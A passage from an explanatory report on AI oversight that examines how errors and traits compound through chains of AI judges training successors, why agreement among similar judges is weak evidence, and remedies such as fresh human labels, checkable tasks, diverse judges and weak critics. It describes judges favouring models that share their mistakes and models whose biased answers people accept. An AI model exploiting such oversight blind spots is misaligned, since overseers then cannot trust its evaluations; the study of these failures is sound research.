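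Preference training, by contrast, made the traits grow under a wide range of settings. In each round, the researchers trained the latest model to prefer its own answers to the original model's. The answers usually stayed coherent, though their sentences became shorter. When each round started again from the original model, the growth mostly stopped. This may be because each round pushes the student further in the same direction, as when a model learned to write 81 headings, and starting again discards the earlier changes.

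Restarting is therefore an easy precaution, although the developer loses whatever the model had learned in between. The result may not hold for real judges. The labels here always favoured the newer model, without a judge choosing between the answers, and a real judge would be less consistent. In the experiment with judges that loved cats and lions, a second round of preference training weakened the trait. Roe and colleagues also used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait.

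### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

A developer might hope to catch a drifting chain by checking whether its judges agree with each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain why this can mislead. Their measure of shared errors is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated.

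Suppose two judges are each right on 80 of 100 pairs. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64 pairs and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 84, with 72 right and 12 wrong, their score is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They are then right 86 percent of the time when they agree (72/84), compared with 94 percent (64/68) if their errors were unrelated. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they are right. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of single picks, and it counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as disagreement.

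Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters accepted 71 percent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama 51 percent.

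They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study can't establish the cause, and those models are now old, but Hossain and colleagues' results for frontier judges are consistent with the finding. Judges in a chain have a further reason to share errors, since each one helped to train the next. A student that agrees with its judge on everything may have learned to do the task well or only to match the judge's preferences.

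### Keeping the inherited share below one

Fresh human labels are the most direct remedy. If they remove a share h of the error in every generation, a becomes (1 − h)a. When a is 1.1, removing a tenth of the error lowers it to 0.99, which is enough to stop the error from growing. The correction that compares a judge's labels with people's on a small sample could do this, but it can't detect errors that the sample misses or that people also make. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that people often chose a model's biased answers when those were also its better ones.

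Tasks with checkable answers don't depend on people's judgement. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a chain on chess puzzles, in which a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model taught a slightly larger one, and so on up to 14 billion. The table shows how many puzzles the largest model solved. The filter is a trust score they trained on puzzles with known solutions.

| How the largest model learned | Puzzles solved (%) |
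|---|---|
| Directly from the smallest model, no filter | 38.1 |
| Through the chain, no filter | 39.1 |
| From correct solutions | 40.0 |
| Directly from the smallest model, filtered | 44.1 |
| Directly from the 8-billion-parameter model, filtered | 46.1 |
| Through the chain, filtered | 48.2 |

The chain helped here, especially when something other than the teacher decided which answers to keep. But a check on chess moves detects only bad chess moves. Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that filtering could amplify biases in the weaker model's representations, and suggest testing whether it favours particular ideological viewpoints.

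For questions without a checkable answer, a developer can look for judges that make different errors. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of weak and strong models on 15 tasks, and the strong model gained more when its initial errors differed from the weak one's. The correlation between similarity of errors and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after they adjusted for the gap in accuracy. Methods that learn how much weight to give each judge, such as Jeon and colleagues', also need judges that don't all err on the same questions. No combination of judges can detect an error that all of them make, which is why a panel of five rejected right answers about former states.

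Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, give the weaker model the easier job of commenting on the stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revises. A mistaken comment does harm only if the stronger model acts on it, so *a* should be lower than when the stronger model is trained to match the weaker model's verdicts. Comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter one from 61.6 to 72.1 percent on a test of following instructions, and from 50.5 to 52.0 percent on hard science questions.

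The researchers then trained strong models to answer as they would have after a critique, but without seeing one. The Phi model's score for following instructions rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent. On a different set of science questions, a Qwen model rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7 over ten rounds of training, but ended at 39.3.

These gains don't show that a weak critic is better than a weak labeller, because Jin and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the weak model's labels. They also kept a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct, so part of the supervision came from some independent check. Some of the benefit may also come simply from trying again. Given 16 attempts at each instruction, the Phi model succeeded at least once on 77.8 percent of instructions without critiques. It succeeded on 88.0 percent with critiques picked, where possible, because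 they had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On science questions, such critiques slightly lowered the success rate, from 83.8 percent to 83.3 percent, while the most helpful critiques raised it to 92.4 percent.

A critic can't point out a fault it doesn't recognize. On a question of values, it may also persuade the stronger model to adopt the critic's leaning, and there is no answer key to check the critique against and reject it.
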